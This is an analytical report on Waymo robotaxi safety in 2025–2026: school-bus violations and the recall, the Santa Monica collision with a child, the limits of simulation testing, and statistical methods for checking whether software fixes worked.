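This majority shows that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses in some numbers after the company had told its regulator that the fault was fixed. It doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because only two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, while the period since then is nearly a year long and the fleet has been bigger. In Austin, publicly known violations fell from 1.5 a week in the autumn of 2025 to one in total between mid-January and late March.

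Waymo's cars may have kept passing stopped school buses for reasons that the remedy was never meant to address. The November update changed how the planner ranked two goals, and that change could be working as Waymo intended while cars still misread a bus's lights or follow bad advice. These are separate engineering defects, but each puts a child stepping off the bus in the same danger, and the recall was supposed to deal with cars that pass stopped school buses. If NHTSA finds that the fix fell short, it can press for a new or wider recall.

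Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. However, a citation requires somebody to notice the violation, and schools close for the summer. Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time, EcoloAuto reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

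### How often people pass stopped buses

Human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year, according to a 2025 survey by the state directors of school transport that School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites. That is about one in 46 encounters, based on a rough estimate of 1.8 billion encounters a year. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo passed after getting a wrong answer from Michigan.

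Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that they did far worse, perhaps by a factor of ten, but neither he nor Waymo has published enough for others to check their claims.

Austin offers the fairest comparison because the same cameras record human drivers and Waymo's cars. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and early December 2025. If its 519 buses each make 20 stops a day and one car has to wait at each stop, human drivers had about 700,000 encounters in that period and were cited in roughly 1 percent of them. Waymo's whole fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and would have met some 14,000 stopped buses between August 19 and November 14. Austin's share of that driving is uncertain, but it was probably no more than 8 percent, going by Waymo's later mileage figures. If it was 8 percent, the cars met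 about 1,100 stopped buses in Austin and illegally passed 1.7 percent of them. If it was 2 percent, they met fewer than 300 and illegally passed nearly 7 percent.

On these figures, Waymo did between two and seven times worse than Austin's drivers that autumn. The guess about how many cars wait at each stop doesn't affect this comparison, because it changes both rates by the same proportion. The comparison could still be wrong if robotaxis in Austin drive at different hours from school buses or on different streets. It also covers a period when many of the cars had a known fault, so it is weak evidence of how they drive now.

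Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police conceded that Waymo's 24 violations looked like a tiny share of more than 7,000, but said that about 98 percent of the drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. His comparison implies that people learn from a ticket and Waymo did not. The 98 percent is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because few drivers would get a second citation by chance. If 7,000 citations fell at random on half a million cars, only about 1.4 percent of the cited drivers would get another in the same period, even if they had learned nothing from the first.

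Waymo has praised the district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. That reduction is also doubtful, because the roughly 7,000 citations appear to cover a single semester.

Knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus would settle most of this. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car. Waymo has said publicly only that it happens thousands of times a week.

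## Children near schools: the Santa Monica collision

Engineers know exactly what a self-driving car should do at a stopped school bus, but traffic rules settle much less about how it should drive on the streets around a school. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl during morning drop-off in Santa Monica, although it was apparently below the speed limit and braked hard as soon as she appeared. People disagree about whether the car should already have slowed down in case a child came out. The collision led to two federal investigations but no recall.

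### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from a school security camera and the car. At about 8:30 a.m. the Waymo dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north in daylight on a dry road.

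Five cars were queuing in the oncoming lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo's lane. She crossed quickly through the gap between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was coming from the other end of the queue, so the Suburban hid her until she stepped out. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when she appeared. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

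The child had come from the car's left, so she was most of the way across its path when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

Waymo is the only source for the speed at impact. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at under 6 mph, and its crash report, copied by Platform Aeronaut, gives 6 mph. Neither account mentions a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions one, along with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in the queue. The difference hardly matters to a driver, since a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 strongly suggests that children are getting out.

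Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Crossing there may affect who was legally at fault, but it is not surprising behaviour for a nine-year-old.

### Whether the car was speeding

College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, written after a visit to the school, concludes that the car was speeding, because signs there set a limit of 15 mph "when children are present." But the article is uncertain about the location of the collision, which it first gave as Pearl Street. The NTSB puts it on 24th Street, about 40 feet past the end of the 15-mph zone, in an adjoining school zone with a limit of 25 mph. The NTSB's version is better supported, so the car was probably traveling 8 mph under the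 limit when the girl appeared.

The Waymo may still have been speeding a moment earlier. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, and the Waymo must have started braking at least 10 feet before it reached the child. If it left the slower zone at 15 mph, it would have had to gain 2 mph in perhaps 20 to 30 feet to reach 17 before she appeared. That takes only gentle acceleration, about a tenth of gravity's, so the car could have obeyed both limits, but the published documents do not show whether it did.

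California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than conditions allow, even below the posted limit, as the law firm GoSuits explains in *Child Injured by Waymo Self-Driving Car Near Grant Elementary in Santa Monica*. Someone driving 17 mph in a 25 mph zone can therefore still be going too fast.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo defended the car by citing its "peer-reviewed model", which indicated that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If so, the car's quick reaction made the collision much less severe, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

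Waymo did not name the model, but Koopman took it to be something like NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The modelled driver is sober and never looks away. Each type of situation has a single estimated reaction time, based on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. Once the driver reacts, braking rises to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, about 85 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, in less than 0.3 seconds. The model also includes swerving.

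If the Waymo and the simulated human braked in the same way, the two impact speeds imply that the human began braking about a quarter of a second later. That difference is plausible because the car's sensors monitor the road continuously. Outsiders could not check it because Waymo had not released the video, The Robot Report noted. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, called for its release, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

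The model's most important assumption is that the simulated human has the same speed and position as the robotaxi when the danger appears. In Santa Monica, that would mean a human already driving past the queue at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues wrote that the model leaves out how a driver manages blocked views, and that their results should not be used to judge whether a car avoids getting into danger.

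That leaves out most of the benefit in their own results, which came from driving that kept emergencies from arising. They reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with Waymo's software. In 79 percent of the simulations, the software avoided the crash without emergency braking or swerving. Emergency action could make a difference in only 16 cases. Fast reactions gave Waymo a small advantage in those cases, with the software avoiding 12 crashes and the model human 10.

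In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver, who slows down before there is anything to react to. He writes that a child appearing from between cars at that hour is not unusual: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff." He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

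### What a slower approach would have changed

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of one second and the model's maximum braking of 8.3 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Approach speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
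|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 25 feet | 11 feet | 36 feet |
| 10 mph | 15 feet | 4 feet | 19 feet |

Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies roughly how far away the girl was. A driver who takes a second to react at 17 mph travels about 25 feet before braking, and braking this hard takes about 4 more feet to slow the car to 14 mph, so she must have appeared about 29 feet ahead. The same driver approaching at 10 mph would have stopped 10 feet short of her. At 15 mph, the speed limit that had ended 40 feet earlier, the driver would have hit her at about 8 mph. By this estimate, an ordinary human driving 2 mph slower would have gotten most of the benefit of the computer's faster reaction.

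The calculation assumes a one-second reaction and ignores the girl's movement and the brief delay before the brakes reach full force. With a reaction time of half a second, the driver at 15 mph would have hit her at about 10 mph, but the driver at 10 mph would still have stopped 5 feet short. A robotaxi can also combine a lower speed with a faster reaction. If the Waymo had approached at 10 mph and reacted a quarter of a second faster than the one-second driver, it would have stopped about 14 feet short.

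Slowing down on this street would have delayed the car very little. If the queue was 125 feet long, passing it at 10 mph instead of 17 would have added three and a half seconds to the empty car's trip. The right speed is easier to choose in hindsight, though, because no driver can know which gap hides a child.

The argument for slowing to 10 mph depends on the combination of a school, the drop-off hour and a queue of cars with children inside, all of which the Waymo had just encountered. A robotaxi that slowed that much for every parked SUV would travel very slowly in some neighbourhoods, and other drivers might not expect it.

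Waymo's defenders can also argue that many parents drive past schools faster than 17 mph. The College Towns writer doubted that anyone could reasonably go much above 20 mph between the closely spaced stop signs, but thought an attentive average driver might have crept past and done better than the robotaxi in this case. Nobody has published the speeds of human drivers on 24th Street at drop-off. A week of radar gun measurements would at least show whether 17 mph was fast for that street.

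### Modelling caution

Waymo researchers had already modelled how a human driver passes an object that may hide a pedestrian, in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The model represents many versions of the scene at once, some with a hidden pedestrian and some without. It compares possible actions over the next four seconds by how well they serve the driver's goals, such as keeping up speed and avoiding a crash, and by how much they would reveal about what the driver can't see. Moving forward slowly can do both, because the car makes progress and the driver gets a better view.

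In June 2026, five months after the collision, Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference driver called ReD, which it said could represent both a driver who anticipates and avoids a risk and one who reacts at the last moment. That would answer much of Koopman's objection, but the published tests do not show that it can do this. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with people in three situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that fails to give way at an intersection. None involved a hidden pedestrian. Waymo did not report what ReD would have done on 24th Street, which would be an obvious test.

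A model of a careful human is a standard for judging the car, but the car's own software still has to drive that way. More recordings may not teach it to. Suppose a fleet passes school queues 100,000 times at 17 mph and a child runs out once. Software trained on those recordings could learn that 17 mph is fine, because no child ran out in the other 99,999. As with closed lanes, engineers would still have to set the priorities, here by deciding how many seconds of delay to accept to prevent one injury.

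### A limit that depends on children

Even the speed limits posted on school-zone signs are difficult for software to apply. A stored map can include an ordinary speed limit, but a limit that applies only at certain hours also requires the school's timetable, including holidays and early closing days. A limit that applies "when children are present" is harder still. The girl was present on 24th Street while she sat in the car and while she stood behind the Suburban, but the Waymo could not see her in either place. Software that waits to detect a child before applying the lower limit will sometimes apply it too late.

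A company could avoid most of this by treating the lower limit as always in force. This would again add a few seconds per trip and make some drivers behind the car impatient. But it would not have been enough in Santa Monica, where the queue stretched past the end of the 15-mph zone and the girl got out beyond it. The software would have needed to apply the lower limit to the whole drop-off area, regardless of where the signs stood.

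People also behave differently near schools. Schumann and colleagues built their model on the observation that drivers normally have to assume others will follow the rules, such as staying in lane, until they see evidence otherwise. Traffic would hardly move without that assumption, but it is unreliable for children outside a school, who get out of cars in the middle of a queue and run because they are late. A crossing guard may even make the street seem more orderly than it is, since the guard doesn't help a child who crosses elsewhere.

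Koopman thinks Waymo arguably should have kept away from schools at these times, given its trouble with school buses. That would be simple to program, but Waymo would have to drop some passengers a few blocks from their destinations. In its crash report, Waymo marked the collision as within its operational design domain.

### Two open investigations

Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day. On January 28, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, covering an estimated 3,067 cars. Investigators are examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones and nearby streets, and whether they keep to posted speed limits. They are also examining the response after the impact, when a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A preliminary evaluation is the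 first formal stage of an NHTSA investigation, after which the agency can close the case or upgrade it to a deeper engineering analysis. The agency has published no finding.

The NTSB's separate investigation, HWY26FH008, is also still open, and the board has not determined a probable cause. It intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Waymo's recalls since January concern flooded roads, freeway closures and police hand signals.

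NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the information outsiders would need to settle the argument. It asked how often each car has driven through a school zone, how the company maps those zones and sets their speed limits, and how the software recognises children and groups of children. It also asked about relevant design changes made in the past three years or planned for the next 120 days. The request included video from the 30 seconds before the impact and the car's speed throughout, which should show how fast it was going in the 15-mph zone. Waymo replied, but its answers are blank in the public copy.

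## What simulation can and cannot find in advance

Companies can simulate a child running out from behind a parked SUV as often as they like, a scene they could not test with real children. By Waymo's own count, its software had driven billions of simulated miles by February 2026. The first disclosed case of a Waymo car entering a closed freeway lane came two months later. Waymo has not said whether its simulations left out such closures, included them but gave the wrong result, or showed failures that engineers overlooked.

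### Replaying a recorded drive

The simplest method is log replay. Engineers feed the sensor readings from a past drive to the new software and compare the path it plans with the one the car took. This is cheap, and everything in the scene really happened.

Replaying a recorded drive stops being accurate once the new software does something the original car didn't. Suppose the original car stopped 30 feet short of some cones, and the new software would have continued at 10 mph. Two seconds later the simulated car should be at the cones, but the recording still shows the view from 30 feet back. Other drivers in the recording also keep responding to the original car, so if the new software brakes where that car kept going, the car behind drives through the simulated car.

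An open-loop test avoids this by scoring the planned path without carrying it out, but the score can mislead. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites research in which models with similar open-loop errors had success rates from 20 to 100 percent when they drove through complex simulated city scenes. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test in which two well-known research models, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89 and 93 percent of runs when they met a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

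Engineers can partly solve this problem by reconstructing the recorded scene in three dimensions and rendering it from the simulated car's position. This works near the original route, but the images become unreliable further away because the cameras never recorded what is there.

Replay is still a good test when the rest of the scene hardly depends on the car, as with a stopped school bus.

### Traffic that reacts, and scenes built by hand

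In reactive simulation, software controls the other road users, so a driver behind the robotaxi brakes when it does. These simulated road users have to behave realistically. Suppose a robotaxi merges into gaps that are slightly too small, and one real driver in 20 refuses to make room. If every simulated driver gives way, the fault never appears. If none do, safe merges look dangerous, and engineers may make the car so cautious that it gets stuck on the ramp. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

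Engineers can also build a scene from scratch. For the police hand-signal crash, they could start with a van passing in front of the officer. A computer could then try ten van lengths, ten speeds for the approaching vehicle, ten positions for the officer and five kinds of obstruction. Those combinations make 5,000 tests, but someone has to think of including the van first.

A closed-track test uses the car's real brakes, tyres and sensors, so it does not depend on a simulator's version of them. But each run takes time and staff, and heavy traffic or a flood is hard to stage. Testers can combine the two methods by driving a real car around an empty track while its computer receives simulated traffic.

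### Generated worlds

The newest method uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will look and change as the car moves through it. Waymo introduced its World Model in February 2026. The company started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the simulation by controlling the simulated car, rearranging the road, signals and traffic, or typing a description. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

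The simulation is appealing because its scenes need not come from Waymo's own driving. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. But it published only videos, with no figures comparing the simulated results with real drives.

Realistic video is poor evidence that a simulator is good for testing. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two other driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one that produced better video was worse at following the actions it was given. They also point out that world models learn mostly from recordings of people driving normally. Such recordings contain few examples of what happens after a car drives through a row of cones, so a world model may be least reliable at simulating the mistakes that testers most want to study.

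Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model should pass a series of checks before anyone relies on its results. The last is a measured match between success in simulation and success on the road. Some evidence of this kind exists for other companies' and researchers' models:

- *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of the Chinese carmaker's driving software. The simulator ranked them in the same order as real cars did for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in size. With only six versions, the true correlations could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.
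- *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared the plans a driving model made from generated images with those it made from the real ones. After four seconds the planned positions typically differed by 15 centimetres, and the choice between going and stopping agreed on 99 percent of frames. The other road users followed recordings, so the check says little about how they would react.

Neither result concerns rare events, but one of Waymo's demonstrations does. It shows a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under flood water, with furniture floating in it. Three months after publishing it, Waymo recalled its fleet because the cars might slow for deep water on faster roads without stopping. The model could evidently simulate a flood, but to find the fault, engineers would have had to put the flood on a fast road and count slowing without stopping as a failure.

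### Making danger more frequent

Dangerous events are rare in a realistic simulator, just as they are on real roads. Importance sampling addresses this problem by making them more frequent and then correcting the results for the change.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and that the software crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 trips, so engineers would need 5 million ordinary simulated trips to see about 50 crashes. If they instead make the sharp cut-in happen on half of all trips, 1,000 trips produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the real probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002:

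estimated crash rate = 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

The answer is the same with 5,000 times fewer trips, but the correction only works for events the simulator can produce. Suppose thick smoke also covers the road on one real trip in 10,000, and the software crashes in a fifth of those cases. The true rate is then three crashes per 100,000 trips. If nobody put smoke in the simulator, the estimate stays at one, and running more trips only narrows the margin of error around that wrong figure.

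Deciding which events to make more frequent is much harder in real traffic, because many vehicles can each do many things at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this decision. Their simulated vehicles normally drove as people do in recorded traffic. At dangerous moments, the network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

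Almost none of the network's training data mattered, a problem known as the curse of rarity. The researchers deleted the uneventful moments and joined the rest together. In a preliminary experiment that aimed only to make the test car crash, they removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on what remained learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

In the basic test, on 400 metres of two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The weighted results also matched ordinary simulation for each type of crash. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, using the open-source driving system Autoware. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic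 would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

These large speed-ups apply to a narrow set of dangers. The study varied how vehicles moved and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues left weather and temporary changes to the road for later work, so the tests included nothing like a closed lane, a flood or a smoke-covered fire scene.

Later research has tried to widen the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied dense reinforcement learning to tests that adapt to the car. TeraSim, a 2025 simulator cited in *WM-Cov* (2026), is meant to uncover unsafe events that nobody has identified. Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested Autoware's driving skills separately, which makes it easier to see what a system cannot do.

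### Waymo's collection of rare events

Testers can also start from rare events that have happened on the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 4,021 recordings of such events from Waymo's logs, each 20 seconds long. Software searched the logs for 11 categories of event. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, it picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. People then checked the selection and kept 30 percent of it.

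That leaves about 0.03 percent of the driving, or one mile in 3,100. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a contest based on the collection, gives 0.003 percent, but the paper's numbers support the higher figure.) Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles a year, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover about 1,300 a week.

The search criteria include road closures for construction, uniformed people directing traffic, flooded roads, emergency vehicles blocking the way and pedestrians hidden from view. So by October 2025 Waymo had a written list of hard cases that covered the subjects of its 2026 recalls and the Santa Monica collision, and it could have foreseen the need to test them. But the list was for a research dataset and does not show what tests Waymo ran on its commercial software.

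To score a drive, trained raters choose the moment when the car has to make a decision and pick three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model sees the camera images up to that moment and plans its own path. If this stays close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score, *s*. Otherwise the score falls quickly with distance:

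score = *s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

Here *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, and the formula applies when *d* is more than 1. For example, a path that is 20 percent beyond the allowed distance from a path with the top rating of 10 gets 6.3. No path gets less than 4.

*Poutine* (2025), which won Waymo's 2025 contest, scored 7.99. The best published result is now 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which adjusts how strongly Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model relies on its own written reasoning. *GGDriver* (2026), a simpler system that only imitates human driving, scored 8.110. Scores may have little room left to rise, because the recorded expert drives score only 8.13, though on a different part of the collection.

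A system that scores well may still be unable to handle roadworks. *GGDriver* scored 8.77 on construction scenes, higher than on intersections, pedestrians or cyclists. But at normal road speeds, the scoring allows a path to be 1.8 metres to one side after five seconds, about half the width of a 12-foot lane. A car that should be in the middle of its lane could therefore straddle the line of cones and still get full marks.

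The score is also open-loop. In the Waymax simulator, it agreed with reactive driving results on the best path 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for distance from the recorded path, according to the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026). But that test compared paths that raters had already chosen, and a model that drives for itself can get into much worse trouble. When *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested the standard Alpamayo 1.5 in closed-loop simulations of rare events, the model collided in half of the work zones. The percentages would fit a test of only about 18 scenes in all, so the exact rate is very uncertain.

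### When the simulator shares the fault

A simulator can contain the same mistake as the software it tests. If an ADS labels a closed lane as open, and engineers build a simulation from those labels, the simulated lane will be open too. The car drives into it and passes the test. Simulation could have missed Waymo's Phoenix failures in April 2026, because a simulation built from the same outdated list of ramps would have had no closures.

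Many simulations skip the sensors and give the planner a finished list of objects. This saves a lot of computing and is a fair test of the planner's priorities, but it can't reveal that the car fails to recognise cones. A simulation that produces camera and lidar data can reveal this if simulated cones look the same to the software as real ones.

Researchers seldom check every stage at which simulated driving can differ from real driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap. Nearly all reported some kind of check, but only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and how safe the outcome is. A study can therefore show that simulated images are realistic without showing that a car that passes a simulated test will be safe on the road.

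Developers reply that the alternatives are worse. Road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a system is as safe as human drivers, and a software update can require new evidence. Road tests also expose the public to the failures testers are looking for. On the objection that simulation tests only what someone has thought of, a Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", and that the new model removes this limit.

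The reply makes a convincing case for using simulation, but is less convincing on the problem of imagining what to test. Even if a model can generate almost anything, a person or a search program still has to decide what to generate and what counts as a failure.

### Which failures a simulator could have caught

| Failure | A test that could have revealed it | What the test depends on |
|---|---|---|
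| Passing stopped school buses after the 2025 update | Replaying past stops with the new software | Enough recorded stops |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Varied cone layouts, with another hazard nearby | Realistic cones and sensor data |
| Driving into floods on fast roads | Deep water at various speeds | Counting "slowed but did not stop" as a failure |
| Moving off after losing sight of a police officer | Vehicles passing between the car and the officer | Someone thinking of the blocked view |
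| Driving into smoke at a fire | Generated camera and lidar data | Smoke that affects the sensors realistically |
| Hitting a pickup towed backwards | A pickup towed at an angle | Someone thinking of that arrangement |
| Stalling in the San Francisco blackout | Simulating the queue for remote assistance | A good estimate of how many cars would ask at once |

The school-bus fault is the clearest missed opportunity, because engineers could have tested for it without inventing any scenes. The flood and the hidden officer are nearly as clear, because a simple simulation without realistic images could have tested how the car responded to each. Simulating the closed lanes would have taken more work, particularly if the software failed to recognise the cones. Failing to foresee the towed pickup is the most understandable, though engineers can include it in every test from now on.

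Other failures lie partly outside the driving software. A remote worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer about a school bus, so to find that weakness Waymo would have had to test its remote staff along with its cars. A simulator could have reproduced the Santa Monica collision in detail without revealing a fault, because a simulation can fail a car for passing a school queue at 17 mph only if someone has already decided that 17 mph is too fast.

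## How anyone can tell that a fix worked

Waymo tested its school-bus fix before releasing it in November 2025 and told NHTSA that the validation had succeeded, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. Tests before a release can only predict how software will behave on the road, so a fix also has to be checked afterwards, usually by waiting to see whether the fault comes back. Statistical methods can be used to calculate fairly exactly how long that wait should be.

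### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with some situation, and that the encounters are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ exp(−*pn*)

If a fleet has had no failures in *n* encounters, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. This is known as the rule of three. The 95 percent means that a fleet with a failure rate of 3/*n* or more would get through *n* encounters without a failure at most one time in 20. After 30 encounters without a failure, the upper bound is still about one failure in ten encounters.

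In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a death rate no worse than that, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

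Waymo's fleet is much bigger, and at 4 million miles a week it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the company changes its software far more often than that. The release that caused the school-bus fault had been in use for 11 weeks when Waymo began replacing it.

Counting miles works better for injuries than for rarer events. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's rate is no higher. Mileage is still a poor way to check whether a single fault has been fixed, because a car can drive a million miles on open freeway without meeting a closed lane.

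### Counting encounters

If a car enters one closed lane in every 1,000 it meets, engineers need about 3,000 clean encounters to show that a fix has brought the rate below that. A failure along the way does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer:

| Failures during the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

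Good fixes sometimes fail such a test. Software that enters a closed lane in only one of every 10,000 encounters has about a 26 percent chance of doing so at least once in 3,000.

Waymo said in May 2026 that its cars passed through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. If one in 100 was on a freeway, the fleet would have 3,000 encounters with freeway construction zones in a month. But Waymo's June remedy also steered cars away from planned closures. If that removed nine in ten of those encounters, collecting 3,000 would take ten months.

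The encounters also have to differ from one another. If a car always does the same thing at the same row of cones, 3,000 passes at 30 sites amount to only 30 tests, and the true failure rate could be almost one site in ten. The effective number of tests is probably somewhere between 30 and 3,000, since light, traffic and the car's position vary from pass to pass. A company should report the number of sites as well as the number of passes.

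Later software changes weaken this evidence, just as they weaken a mileage record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume conditions stay the same. Its author still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic. The author and colleagues also reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask by how much driving increases the confidence engineers already had from designing and testing the car.

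That approach can shorten or lengthen the wait, depending on how confident engineers are at the start. Suppose a fault would occur in one encounter in 100,000 if the fix works and in one in 1,000 if it fails. If engineers start out 90 percent sure that the fix works, 1,000 clean encounters reduce the chance that it failed from 10 percent to 4 percent. If they start at 50 percent, perhaps because faults recurred after earlier corrections, the same 1,000 encounters leave a 27 percent chance that it failed, and it takes 3,000 to reduce that chance to about 5 percent. Waymo has good reason to start nearer 50 percent, because faults recurred after three corrections for closed lanes.

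### A quiet summer on the freeways

Waymo's June update seemed to work at first. Riders returned to the Phoenix freeways at the end of July, and Waymo has disclosed no entries into closed lanes before October 1. Its cars then entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days.

Those entries prove that the fault, or one very like it, survived the update, but the update may still have made failures less frequent. In the spring Waymo disclosed 13 entries in 38 days, almost the same number. If its cars met twice as many freeway closures in the autumn, the failure rate fell by more than half.

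The quiet summer is equally hard to interpret. Two invented histories would both produce it:

| | Few closures in summer | Many closures in summer |
|---|---|---|
| Closures met in August and September | 500 | 11,000 |
| Entries | 0 | 0 |
| Closures met from October 1 to November 9 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Entries | 11 | 11 |

With 500 closures, a car that fails at one closure in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of a summer without a failure, so the software need not have changed by October. With 11,000 closures, the same failure rate would produce such a summer only about once in 60,000. Something, such as a new software release or a new kind of road, would almost certainly have made the car's performance worse, and engineers should look for it. Exposure may have grown, because Waymo brought freeway service back one city at a time, and CBS News reports that Austin's freeways were added in September.

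A short period without incidents is even weaker evidence that a fix worked. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days before the company changed their operational design domain on November 6. At that rate, they would go three days without an entry about half the time, even if nothing had changed. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry to be confident that the new limits had helped at all, and longer if entries tend to cluster, but three cars entered closed lanes on the third day.

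The repair for police hand signals is harder still to check on the road. The Straits Times describes a single collision behind that recall, in May 2026, and Waymo did not start sending out a fix until mid-September. Every car still had the fault during those four months, yet Waymo has disclosed no second crash of this kind. Another four months without one would therefore be no evidence that the repair works, and a staged test on a track would show more.

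### No citations since March

When NHTSA opened its recall query over school buses in November 2026, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a person notices it and the police decide to act, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault led to no citation.

If one violation in 20 leads to a citation, a fleet with no citations could still have illegally passed about 60 stopped buses, because the rule of three puts the upper limit on its expected citations at three. The share of violations that lead to a citation must vary a great deal from city to city, since Austin has cameras on every school bus and other cities rely on witnesses. The Los Angeles school district told Blad in January 2026 that it had no documented traffic violations by robotaxis around its buses. This may be because Waymo's cars drive well there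 or because nobody recorded their mistakes.

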